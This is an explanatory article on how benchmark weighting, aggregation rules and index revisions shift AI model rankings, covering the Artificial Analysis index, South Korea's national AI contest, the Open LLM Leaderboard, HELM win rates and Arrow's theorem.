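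Dropping the easy problems can reverse the ranking of weaker models. Suppose one model solves 28 easy problems and 4 hard ones, and another solves 22 easy and 7 hard. The first leads 32 to 29 on the full test, but the second leads 7 to 4 on the hard subset. A developer choosing among small, cheap models might well care about the 30 easy problems that no longer count.

The selection may also put the original seven models at a slight disadvantage. A problem stays in the subset if any of them failed it even once in 35 attempts, and some of those failures were probably due to chance. If their published scores use the same attempts, those failures still count against them, while newer models are scored on new attempts at the same problems.

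### How much science would put Astra first?

In version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 leads on three of the nine evaluations, GPT-6 Astra on two, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder Full on one each. Any of the six would therefore rank first if an evaluation it leads on carried all the weight, but some would need extreme weights to do so. For example, Gemini 4 Argon is eight points behind Opus 5.5 overall and leads only on AutomationBench-AA, which has a weight of 5 per cent.

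Astra needs a much smaller change, because it trails Opus 5.5 by only one point, 57 to 58, and is stronger in science. With both models at maximum effort, Astra leads by 63 per cent to 59 on Terminal-Bench-Science. It also leads by 72 to 61 on the CritPt subset, but its score comes from high effort and Opus 5.5's from maximum effort. Terminal-Bench-Science makes up 60 per cent of the science category and CritPt 40 per cent. Assuming for now that Astra would also score 72 at maximum effort, the category averages are 66.6 for Astra and 59.8 for Opus 5.5, a lead of 6.8 points.

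Since Opus 5.5 is still a point ahead overall, it must lead the other three categories by an average of

(1 + 0.25 × 6.8) / 0.75 = 3.6 points

If the other categories split the remaining weight equally, the break-even weight for science is 3.6 / (3.6 + 6.8), or about 35 per cent instead of 25.

Rounding makes this estimate very uncertain. The true gap between the totals could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two points, and Astra's lead in science could be from 5.8 to 7.8, so the break-even weight could be between 25 and 44 per cent. It would be higher if Astra did worse on CritPt at maximum effort. A score of 66, for example, would raise the central estimate to 39 per cent.

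Terminal-Bench-Science allows Astra and Opus 5.5 to be compared entirely at maximum effort. If its weight rose and those of the other tests shrank in proportion, Astra would pass Opus 5.5 when Terminal-Bench-Science made up about 32 per cent of the index, up from 15. Because the scores are rounded, the crossover could be anywhere from 15 to 49 per cent. Astra's four-point lead on the test's 70 tasks also isn't very secure, since the choice of tasks alone gives a score near 60 per cent a standard error of up to six points.

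The effort setting affects scores far more than any of these weights do. Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, which costs about a tenth as much per task. Someone with a limited budget might prefer GPT-6.1 Sol to either leader, because it scores 55 at $1.27 per task, compared with $6.24 for Astra and $10.04 for Opus 5.5.

### Why the index keeps changing

Artificial Analysis gives saturation as one reason for its revisions. It removed IFBench and GPQA Diamond because the best models had become too hard to tell apart on them. Removing such tests lowers the leaders' scores but does little to change their order. The choice of replacement tests affects the order more.

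Saturation can't explain every removal. The blogger datamager estimated when each test in the index would become too easy for the leading models, and expected τ³-Banking and SciCode to remain useful past 2028. Artificial Analysis replaced τ³-Banking in September 2026 and dropped SciCode in October. Its *AI Model Evaluations* now lists SciCode as under review.

To make the index more realistic, the company has also shifted it from exam questions towards work that takes many steps and produces files, code or changes in business software. Some of the newer tests use gated scores, which give no credit for a task if the model breaks a specified rule. These choices are reasonable for buyers who want to automate office work, but they change what the index measures, so an older model that falls in the ranking may be just as good as before at answering questions.

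The company also wants to stop developers from tuning their models to its tests. Tests with private questions or answers made up about a fifth of the index in version 4.1, 40 per cent in version 4.2, 45 per cent in version 4.3 and 60 per cent in version 5. Private tests are harder to game, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes like those Epoch had to fix in FrontierMath.

Artificial Analysis publishes its prompts and grading rules, along with small public samples of AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience. It uses a panel of Claude, GPT and Gemini models to judge the work on AA-Briefcase, to limit favouritism towards any one family. In September it replaced the judges for the pairwise comparisons. An outsider would need the private tasks, the same judges and the same software to reproduce a score.

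The timing of version 4.2 is also a concern. It came one day after the index had shown no improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and it moved Astra ahead. Artificial Analysis said that it had been building parts of version 5 for months and had held back updates during recent launches. That is plausible, and each change has a sensible reason. But if a publisher revises an index only when its results look wrong, the index will drift towards what people already expect. A fixed revision schedule would largely prevent this. Publishing the leading models' scores under both versions would at least show how much each revision moved them.

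### Comparing scores across versions

A score from one version of the index means little in another. datamager found that the highest score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later, even though the models plainly improved. datamager attributes the drop to harder tests and says that the weights stayed the same, but Artificial Analysis changed the weights too. To compare old rankings, datamager had to recover them from the Internet Archive because Artificial Analysis no longer displayed them.

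Artificial Analysis can run old models on new tests, but that costs money, and version 5 left out many old models. Globaia, which used the index to chart AI progress since 2023, switched to Epoch's index in November because version 5 had re-scored only the newest models. Raschka, who runs an online gallery of model architectures, found at the start of November that only 15 of the 87 models with a matching Artificial Analysis page had a version 5 score.

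Raschka also points out that readers can't always reconstruct a total from the published component scores. The company freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the model to the index, while the rating on the model's page can keep changing. The difference may be small. The four category scores that Raschka calculated for Mistral Large 4 average 26.05, and its official total is 26.0. But a difference of a few tenths would matter between models as close as Opus 5.5 and Astra.

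With version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index to compare models from different years on what it describes as a single scale that stays consistent over time. Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, it uses item response theory, so adding a harder test does not necessarily lower the models' scores.

datamager had built a scale of this kind from the company's data a few months earlier, fixing each model's score permanently once it was on the scale. New tests then can't change past results, but an error in a model's first estimate also stays. Epoch refits its whole index instead, so old scores can shift by a few points as new evidence comes in.

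The fewer old models Artificial Analysis re-tests, the more comparisons across years depend on those few, which link the old tests to the new ones as model Q did in the Epoch example. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) also cautions that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which standard IRT methods were designed.

Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* uses the Progress Index to chart progress over time. It still ranks the leading models of each developer and country by the Intelligence Index, whose weights the company sets by hand.

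## South Korea's national AI contest, where the benchmark leader came last

In August 2026 the South Korean government used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to help decide which AI developers to keep funding. Of the four teams still in the contest, Motif Technologies, a startup with fewer than 30 people, had the highest index score by ten points. It came last overall, and the government eliminated it. The index was worth 25 of the contest's 100 points, and Motif had the lowest score on everything else.

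### How the contest worked

The government announced the project in June 2025 because it wanted a model that Korean organisations could train and run without depending on a foreign company. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, describe a tournament with a budget of about $350 million. Roughly every six months, the government evaluates the teams, drops the weakest and gives its resources to the others. Five teams started. In the first stage, NC AI finished last, and the government also disqualified Naver Cloud for using components from Alibaba's models. That left three teams, one fewer than planned, so the government held an extra competition, which Motif won. The government will pick two winners in the final stage early in 2027, according to 박 (2026), in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*.

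The second stage gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessment and 25 for user tests. The benchmark points were split between the index, worth 25, and National Information Society Agency (NIA) tests of mathematics, knowledge, long documents, safety, reliability, Korean and following instructions, worth 15. According to *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026), ten outside experts marked each team's strategy and technology, its results and plans, and its likely contribution to the wider economy, while in the user tests 49 heads of AI startups could award up to 15 points and 185 members of the public up to 10.

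### From index scores to points

Motif's model scored 47 on the index, ahead of Upstage's with 37, SK Telecom's with 35 and LG AI Research's with 31. *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은* (유, 2026) gives Motif's index score as 47.4, and a quarter of that rounds to the 11.9 contest points Motif received. The ministry in charge therefore seems to have divided index scores by four, which also fits the published four-team average of 9.48 points. If so, Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index gave it a lead of about 4 contest points.

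Motif's individual scores appear in a newspaper column by 이 (2026), *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*. The other teams' scores follow, to within about 0.1, from the published totals, averages and top scores and from the gaps between first and fourth place that 안 (2026) reports in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*. The last column applies the formula for effective weight to these scores:

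| Component (maximum) | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index (25) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 | −66% |
| NIA tests (15) | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 | 14% |
| Experts (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 | 48% |
| Users (25) | 19.1 | 18.1 | 18.9 | 14.1 | 104% |
| Total (100) | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 | 100% |

The index has a negative effective weight because the team with the highest index score had the lowest total. With only four teams, this mostly reflects Motif's own result. The experts had the largest nominal weight but less than half the effect of the users, because their marks hardly differed between teams. If the experts had given Motif 29.5 points, the same as LG, it would still have come last, with a total of 68.2. With any other team's user score, Motif would have had at least 69.8 points and survived.

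Motif objected that the scoring had shrunk a gap of 16 points to about four. 이 defends the smaller gap as a correction, arguing that nobody knows exactly what a difference in index scores means. Neither description is quite right, because a weight of 25 per cent shrinks every gap on a 100-point scale to a quarter of its size. The gaps stay in proportion, so the weighting doesn't correct for anything.

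Motif has a better case about how index scores were converted to points. The index runs to 100, but the leader in June, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, which would have earned only 15 of the 25 points. On the other components, the four Korean teams averaged between 70 and 87 per cent of the maximum. If the index leader had received the full 25 points and the others a proportional share, Motif would have finished on 78.9 and LG on about 77.6, so LG would have been eliminated instead.

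But there is no obvious reason to treat only the index this way. Giving each component's leader full marks would have put Motif last again, about 0.6 points behind LG. Min–max normalisation of every component would have left Motif with 25 points, from full marks on the index and zero on everything else.

The contest used version 4.1.1 of the index, which Artificial Analysis replaced with version 5 less than three weeks after the results. The new tests and weights could have changed the order of the four models as well as their scores. The best downloadable model scores 32 on version 5, which would have earned only 8 points in the contest.

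### The weight at which Motif would have survived

Only one team had to leave, so Motif needed to overtake just LG. It led LG by 4.0 of the 40 benchmark points, or 10 per cent of the maximum, and trailed by 7.2 of the other 60 points, or 12 per cent. If the balance within each group stays the same, the break-even weight for benchmarks is

12 / (12 + 10) = 54.5 per cent

So benchmarks would have had to count for about 55 points instead of 40. To win the stage, Motif would also have had to pass SK Telecom and Upstage, which would have required benchmarks to count for about 68 points.

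If the index's weight had been raised and the other weights reduced in proportion, Motif would have been saved at about 37 per cent and placed first at about 47 per cent. 이 considers 20 to 30 per cent reasonable for an outside index, and Motif would have come last anywhere in that range. Without the index, every other team would have matched or beaten Motif on every remaining component, so no choice of weights for those components could have saved it.

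### Motif's objection and the ministry's answer

Motif at first accepted the result but filed a formal objection on 27 August. Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that the company asked for detailed scores, the experts' criteria and an explanation of why experts and benchmarks disagreed so much. It also asked whether the user tests were blind, meaning users didn't know whose model they were trying. Motif said it wasn't trying to overturn the result or return to the contest.

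The ministry replied that the project was meant to promote practical use as well as performance. After the first stage, it had raised the points for usability in the expert assessment from 10 to 15. It said the participating companies had agreed to the criteria and that it had announced them publicly. It released all the scores that evening. Motif then questioned how the experts had marked and who they were, which annoyed its competitors. One of them said Motif kept changing the target of its complaints (장, 김 and 이, 2026, *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례"*).

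The government agency handling the appeal dismissed it on 10 September. According to 김 (2026), in *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*, the notice reportedly didn't address Motif's arguments or give specific reasons, but the ministry promised to explain the decision to the company separately.

The user scores decided the outcome, but Kan and colleagues report that none of the tests were blind and that it is unclear what tasks people tried. Users may have preferred models from SK Telecom and LG because they knew the names. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since Upstage, a startup like Motif, scored only a point less than SK Telecom. Motif's interface may also have lowered its score. An executive quoted by 서 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, pointed out that usability depends on the interface and connected tools as well as the model. If Motif simply had a less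 polished interface, its user score is too weak a measure of the model to justify a weight of 25 points.

Kan and colleagues criticise the expert assessment even more strongly, arguing that criteria such as future plans and effects on the wider economy favour large companies. They call Motif's last place baffling given its lead on the index. Their criticism of the criteria is fair, but the experts were not the only cause of the elimination.

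### The charge of over-optimisation

Developers can raise a benchmark score by training a model on material that closely resembles the test, without making it much better at anything else. Motif came under suspicion of doing this when AfterQuery, an American data company, announced that it had been the only data partner for Motif's model. AfterQuery finds a model's weak areas and supplies data and training methods to improve them. A competitor told 장 and colleagues that Motif should publish its scores from before and after the partnership. Motif answered that the partnership was meant to improve the model's performance as an agent, not just its benchmark scores.

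According to 이, Motif bought a dataset related to the index but denies doing any separate training to raise its score, and nobody has established any wrongdoing. Before the results, a ministry official told 서 (2026) that the evaluation would consider whether a model was excessively optimised for particular tests (*독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*).

The NIA results are weak evidence of over-optimisation. Motif scored about the same as LG on the NIA tests, despite leading it by 16 points on the index. Over-optimisation could explain this, but so could the content of the tests, since NIA's cover Korean and safety while the index tests English text. The four teams' NIA scores also lie within 0.7 points of one another. Comparing scores from before and after the partnership wouldn't settle the question either, because good general training data would also raise them. Comparing the models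 on new private tests of the same skills would be a better check. If Motif's lead mostly disappeared on those tests, the charge of over-optimisation would be much more convincing.

### Choosing weights by purpose

Much of the dispute is about the contest's purpose. Motif said in a statement that the project's central goal was to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models (유, 2026, *모티프테크놀로지스, 독파모 2차 평가에 이의제기···"기준·결과 공개해야"*). Based on Claude Fable 5's June score of 60, that would be 57 points on the index. Motif was ten points short but much closer than any other team. If this was the main goal, a weight of 25 per cent for the index looks low.

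In an earlier column, *독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는*, 이 (2026) argues that the project exists to give Korean industry and government AI that they can control and use. Such a model has to handle Korean law and administration, run reliably with many users at once and connect to a company's own databases. The index tests none of these directly, so the ministry's weights make more sense for this purpose.

Neither purpose gives a reason to weight tasks by difficulty. A tax office gains little from a model that can solve the index's research-level physics problems, but it may gain a lot from one that reliably answers ordinary questions in Korean.

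Choosing weights by purpose works only if the purpose is clear in advance. A professor quoted by 서 asked the government to set specific usability targets before the third stage, so that companies can prepare and accept the result. Other experts proposed using a wider mix of benchmarks and measuring factors such as response time and running cost.

Published weights also affect what developers build. 이 warns that if the index alone had decided the contest, every team would have spent the next round training for it, and public money would have gone into raising scores on a private American company's leaderboard. On this view, the right weight depends partly on how developers will respond to it.

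### A formal model of weights and incentives

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) expresses this idea mathematically by adapting a principal–agent model from economics, in which one party sets a reward and another decides how much effort to make. Here a benchmark designer publishes the weights, and an AI lab decides how much to invest in improving its results on each item.

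With a single item, the model needs only a few quantities. Let v be the item's weight in the benchmark, w the value to society of better performance on it, and x how easily the lab can improve. The lab invests until further improvement would cost more than it adds to the score. In the model, this raises performance by xv and costs the lab ½xv². Results also vary by chance, for example because two identical training runs can turn out differently. If s is the variance of the results and r measures how much the lab dislikes risk, this uncertainty is equivalent to a further cost of ½rsv². The designer chooses v to maximise the benefit to society minus both costs:

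wxv − ½xv² − ½rsv²

The best weight is

v = w × x / (x + rs)

If results had no random variation, or the lab didn't mind risk, the best weight for an item would be w, its value to society. Otherwise the best weight is lower, especially for items that are noisy or hard to improve. When x is 1, an item should get 80 per cent of the weight its value alone would justify if rs is 0.25, and 50 per cent if rs is 1.

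For many items the solution has the same form,

v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

where v and w are now lists with one number per item. The matrix M records how easily the lab can improve on each item, including how far training for one item also helps with others, and Σ records the random variation in the results.

Difficulty isn't in this formula, but it can affect the weights indirectly. Scores on an item far beyond current systems may take a lot of effort to improve, and the item will then get less weight if its results are noisy. A hard item that is just coming within reach can get a high weight if society values it.

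Haupt and colleagues estimated value, ease of improvement and noise separately for items from OLMES, a collection of standard multiple-choice tests that includes MMLU and HellaSwag, but they did not calculate a complete set of weights for a real benchmark. To measure value, they used a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to take over or help with, and had a language model match test items to kinds of work. In a sample of 317 items, each of the 52 mathematics items had at least one general-knowledge item that dominated it on both measures of workers' wishes.

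To estimate how easily a lab could improve on each item, the researchers compared versions of a four-billion-parameter model that had received different amounts of training. For half of the items, the cheapest method was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. For 14 per cent, it was more pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and improving on these items cost a median of 29 times as much. Equal weights would therefore tend to encourage labs to focus on the items that are cheaper to improve on. To estimate noise, the researchers compared eight training runs of a smaller model, identical except for their random starting conditions. After adjusting for difficulty, HellaSwag was about three times as noisy as MMLU.

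The low value of mathematics in these results depends on asking workers what they want from AI at work. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out groups such as scientists, consumers and firms. A benchmark for mathematicians would need different values. Their models were far smaller than the leading ones, so the estimates of cost and noise may not apply to those.

In the Korean contest, ten experts' marks for future plans are probably quite noisy, so under the formula they should count for less than the importance of those plans would suggest. But a competitor of Motif's told 장 and colleagues that just cutting the benchmarks' share would make the poorly explained expert marks count for more. 이 would keep the weight on usability but measure it by how often a model completes realistic tasks. Under the formula, this would reduce the noise, so usability could keep a weight closer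 to its full value.

The formula is less helpful with over-optimisation, because it gives an improvement on an item the same value whether training made the AI system more useful or only taught it the style of the test. A designer who expects labs to train for the test could lower w for the items that are easiest to game. How much to lower it depends on how much of the improvement carries over to real work, which the formula doesn't measure.

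## Random weights and win rates: the Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM

South Korea's ministry had to choose one set of weights, but anyone who has the component scores can try thousands. Sha and Zhao tried random weights on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked thousands of downloadable models on six benchmarks. The leader changed in 12 to 63 per cent of trials, depending on how unequal the weights were. HELM, a family of leaderboards from Stanford University, long ranked models instead by how often each beat the others. Under that method, adding a new model can change the order of two old ones.

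### Harder benchmarks and a new scale

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, replaced all the tests on its leaderboard in 2024. According to its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, models had reached human level on several of the old tests, some had probably trained on the questions, and some tests contained errors. The six new tests were MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BBH, IFEval, the hardest problems from MATH, and MuSR, a set of long puzzles such as murder mysteries. According to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, some models moved by as many as 59 places, but these were not rank reversals because the questions had changed too.

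Hugging Face also began to rescale scores against chance:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

Subtracting the chance score lowers every model's score by the same amount, so only the division that follows can change the ranking. It stretches some benchmarks more than others. On a test with four options, such as GPQA, chance is 25 per cent, so the remaining 75 points are stretched to 100 and each raw point becomes 1.33 rescaled points. MATH requires open answers, so its points are not stretched. GPQA therefore gained a third more weight relative to MATH.

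Hugging Face illustrates the effect of rescaling with two models. The first scores 0 on a test with open answers and 52 on a test with two options, while the second scores 10 and 40. The first has the higher raw average, 26 to 25, but the second leads after rescaling, 5 to 2. The order changes because scores below chance count as zero, which cuts the first model's lead on the two-option test from 12 points to 4. Without that rule, stretching the range between chance and a perfect score to run from 0 to 100 would double the lead to 24 points, and the first model would stay ahead. The rule is sensible, since a score of 40 on a two-option test is probably just bad luck.

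### Drawing weights at random

Sha and Zhao drew the weights from a *Dirichlet distribution*, which generates sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. In its uniform version, every possible set of weights is equally likely. This is like breaking a stick at five random points and using the lengths of the six pieces as the weights. The pieces are usually very unequal. On average, the longest makes up 41 per cent of the stick and the shortest less than 3 per cent.

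A setting called α controls how far the weights stray from equality. The uniform version has an α of 1, and higher values keep all six weights closer to one sixth, or 16.7 per cent. The middle column below follows from the distribution's formula:

| α | Standard deviation of each weight | Trials in which the leader changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 points | 12% |
| 5 | 7 points | 19% |
| 1 | 14 points | 38% |
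| 0.1 | 29 points | 63% |

Under uniform draws of the weights, 23 of the 4,576 models reached first place at least once, so the weights mattered only for choosing among a few strong candidates. The original leader kept first place in 62 per cent of these draws and in 88 per cent of the draws near equal weights. Sha and Zhao's conclusion that the top spot is a weighting convention is therefore too strong.

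The percentages describe what happens under random weights, not the probability that the leader is worse than another model. Few people would want a ranking that used some of these weights, such as 41 per cent for one benchmark and 3 for another. Some of the changes may also be trivial, with one near-copy replacing another, because many models on the leaderboard were variants or mixtures of the same few originals.

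A user with a specific need can learn more from a single benchmark than from the overall ranking. The leader ranked 441st on MATH, so someone who wanted a model for mathematics had hundreds of better choices.

### Redundant benchmarks and hidden weight

MMLU-Pro and BBH ranked the 4,576 models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.96. Each benchmark has a sixth of the total weight, so if the two measure the same ability, that ability gets a third. Removing MMLU-Pro reduces that share to a fifth and raises the weight of each of the other four benchmarks from 16.7 to 20 per cent. As the first section noted, removing it left Kendall's tau at 0.946 but dropped the leader to fourth place.

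Removing MMLU-Pro put three models ahead of the old leader, so each must have scored lower than the leader on that benchmark. The leader's advantage on MMLU-Pro evidently didn't carry over fully to BBH, despite the high correlation between the two benchmarks. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten.

Sha and Zhao measure redundancy across the whole set with a quantity they call *effective dimensionality*. They split the variation in scores into independent patterns and calculate

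ED = 1 / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the share of the variation that pattern i accounts for. The result would be 6 if six patterns had equal shares and 1 if a single pattern accounted for everything. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the largest pattern had a share of 75.6 per cent, which by itself limits the result to 1.75. The full calculation gives 1.7, so the six benchmarks ranked models almost as if there were only two.

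Keeping only three benchmarks chosen for their independence (IFEval, MATH and MuSR) changed the ranking much more than dropping MMLU-Pro did. Tau fell to 0.837, and only five of the original top ten models stayed in the top ten. Removing overlapping benchmarks therefore affects the ranking, and someone still has to decide how much each remaining skill should count.

Sha and Zhao also compared the rankings from every possible set of four benchmarks with the ranking from the full six. The best set had a tau of 0.943 and the worst 0.764, so between 3 and 12 per cent of pairs changed order. They conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. The comparison doesn't fully support this, because they don't give a tau for the random weights, and leaving out two benchmarks amounts to giving them a weight of zero. It is better evidence that extreme changes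 in weights have large effects. The best set also reproduces the full ranking well partly because it includes both MMLU-Pro and BBH, and so counts the same skill twice, as the full six do.

One remedy is to make similar benchmarks share their weight. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) tested this on 148 benchmarks and 354 model configurations. It divides each benchmark's weight by the sum of its similarities to every benchmark in the set, including itself, based on their descriptions. A benchmark unlike any other keeps its full weight, while two identical ones get half each. Adding copies of existing benchmarks moved models by an average of 1.95 places under equal weights and 0.63 under the shared weights.

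Both shifts are small in a list of 354. The two weightings also predicted rankings on left-out benchmarks about equally well, so sharing weight made the ranking harder to distort but not measurably more accurate. Sharing weight can even make the ranking worse when developers report different benchmarks, because a model tested on only one of several similar benchmarks gets only that benchmark's reduced weight. Lin and Lin solve this by calculating the weights separately for each model from the benchmarks it was tested on.

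Descriptions of test questions can also be a poor guide to whether the questions are redundant. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, but models' scores on them correlate at 0.95 on average. By contrast, Sha and Zhao found that programming tasks in BigCodeBench that use the same software library were hardly more likely than others to have the same models succeed or fail.

### What makes a ranking stable

The formula for the Dirichlet distribution shows when random weights are likely to reverse two models. Suppose that one leads the other by an average of g points over K benchmarks, and that its leads on the separate benchmarks have a standard deviation of s. Under random weights, the overall lead still averages g, but it varies with a standard deviation of

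s / √(Kα + 1)

With six benchmarks, an average lead of 1 point and an s of 5, this standard deviation is 1.9 points under uniform draws and 0.6 points when α is 10. The two models would swap ranks in roughly 30 per cent of the uniform draws and 6 per cent of the draws near equal weights. A leader with several close rivals is more likely to lose first place, since any of them could overtake it. Rankings are stable when the leads are large compared with how much they vary between benchmarks.

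Weights may matter more for the order of the strongest models than for the order of those just below them, because benchmarks may rank the strongest less consistently. Sha and Zhao sorted the models by overall score and calculated effective dimensionality for groups of 500. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They suggest that leading developers train for different goals, so their models have more varied strengths.

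*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) is a more stable test. It gave nine models 100 tasks from the work of junior investment bankers, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. Experienced bankers wrote an average of 150 pass-or-fail criteria per task and weighted each 1, 3, 5 or 10 by importance. In a task with 150 criteria, even a criterion with a weight of 10 can't decide more than about 6 per cent of the score. The nine models ranked in the same order in each of three complete runs.

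GPT-5.4 also stayed first under three different scoring rules. It had the highest weighted score and the largest share of tasks, 16 per cent, above a threshold that Lau and colleagues had matched to bankers' ratings. It also led when a task counted only if the model met every criterion with a weight of 10, but only narrowly, passing 2 per cent of tasks while most of the other models passed 1 per cent. Different weights would be most likely to affect the ranking of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because their scores were the closest and they did well on different tasks.

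The averaging method may also matter little. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of long documents unrelated to Li and colleagues' adaptive test of the same name, combines three category scores with a harmonic mean, which penalises one very low score. Scores of 90, 90 and 30 have an ordinary average of 70 but a harmonic mean of 54 (the paper gives 50.6). Yet switching to the ordinary average or a geometric mean moved none of the 26 models by more than three places, probably because few models had scores as uneven as those in the example.

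### Win rates and the effect of new models

HELM (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*) originally ranked models by *mean win rate*, the share of other models that a model outscores on a task, averaged across tasks. This avoids adding up scores in different units and gives every task equal influence. It also counts a lead of 0.1 points as much as a lead of 30, so saturated tests keep their influence even when the remaining differences are mostly noise.

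In the invented example below, models X and Y are the only ones on the leaderboard until Z joins:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Mean score | Win rate before Z | Win rate with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 75 | 70 | 50 | 45 | 64.0 | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 78 | 72 | 68 | 60 | 56 | 66.8 | 40% | 70% |
| Z | 60 | 55 | 50 | 55 | 50 | 54.0 | – | 20% |

X beats Y on three of the five tasks and ranks first. When Z is added, it loses to Y on every task but beats X on tasks 4 and 5. Y therefore wins all five of its comparisons with Z and X wins only three, so Y overtakes X even though neither has changed any answers.

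The new order isn't necessarily worse. Z beats X on tasks 4 and 5 because Y's leads over X there are wide enough for Z's scores to fall between X's and Y's. Adding Z therefore makes the win rate partly reflect the size of Y's leads, and Y has the higher mean score. But the order depends on which other models are on the list, which gives Y's developer a reason to submit a weaker version of Y.

The same thing happens with real scores. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 models on HELM's world history questions by combining their ranks for accuracy, speed and length of output. This method gives the same order as win rates when there are no ties. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, which had been fifth. Llama-2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered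 Claude's speed rank by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. The researchers found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

Win rates better resist another kind of manipulation, which is training a model on the test questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) calculates how many of BBH's 24 tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. For the median model, it was 13 tasks under the mean score and 22 under the mean win rate. A near-perfect score on one task can offset deficits on many others in a mean score, but the most one task can add to a win rate is a win over every rival.

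HELM later switched from win rates to mean scores, as in *HELM Arabic* (2025), a leaderboard from Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs HELM. With mean scores, adding a model can no longer reorder the others, but the scale of each test affects the ranking again. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, keeps the win rate and adds a second score that measures each model's errors against a fixed baseline, so the size of a lead also counts. HELM is no longer actively developed; it entered maintenance mode in June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

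A mean can hide a serious weakness. *Position* (2026) re-ranks two HELM leaderboards by each model's lowest score. On HELM Capabilities, Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from fifth place to twelfth because it scored only 0.28 on Omni-MATH, a set of difficult math problems. On HELM Lite, which has 54 models and ten tests, the top five by mean and the top five by lowest score share no models, although the two rankings correlate at 0.89. Ranking by lowest score is much more extreme than using the harmonic mean, because it gives all the weight to each model's worst test. If even good models score low on one test, that test will decide most of the ranking.

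### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that problems like these are unavoidable for a large class of rules. His theorem covers *ordinal* rules, which use only the order of the models on each task and ignore the size of the gaps. If there are at least three models and two tasks, no ordinal rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of task rankings.
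- It always produces a complete and consistent ranking, so that a model above Y is also above every model that Y is above.
- If every task puts X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- No single task always decides the order by itself.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how each task orders those two models.

Mean win rate fails the last condition, known as *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, as the example with Z shows. Majority voting, which puts X above Y if X wins on more tasks, meets that condition but can produce cycles. On HELM's formal logic questions, a majority vote over accuracy, speed and output length puts GPT-4 above Qwen1.5 by two measures to one, Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4.

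The theorem doesn't cover mean scores, because they use the size of the gaps between models' scores. As long as each test has a fixed scale, the order of two models by mean score depends only on their own results. Taking the mean requires assuming that a point on one test is worth a set number of points on another. Min–max normalisation makes the order depend on other models again, as the first section showed.

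Arrow's theorem also shows only that a rule must fail for at least one combination of rankings, which may be rare. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues found that, for small groups of HELM models, majority voting produced a consistent ranking in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent for random rankings. It always produced one when it combined three measures of accuracy, because the measures mostly agreed. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, it did so in 81 per cent of cases.

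### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured how far this problem extends beyond ordinal rules. Their measure of a benchmark's diversity is 0 when every task ranks the models identically and close to 1 when the rankings are as varied as random ones. They compared diversity with how much the overall ranking can shift after changes that don't alter the ranking on any task.

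For seven benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of the correct answers in the answer key with random ones. On average, this shrinks every gap between systems' scores on a task by the same proportion, which is equivalent to giving the task less weight. They then searched for the amount of randomization in each task that changed the ranking most, which in effect meant looking for the most disruptive weights rather than drawing typical ones as Sha and Zhao did.

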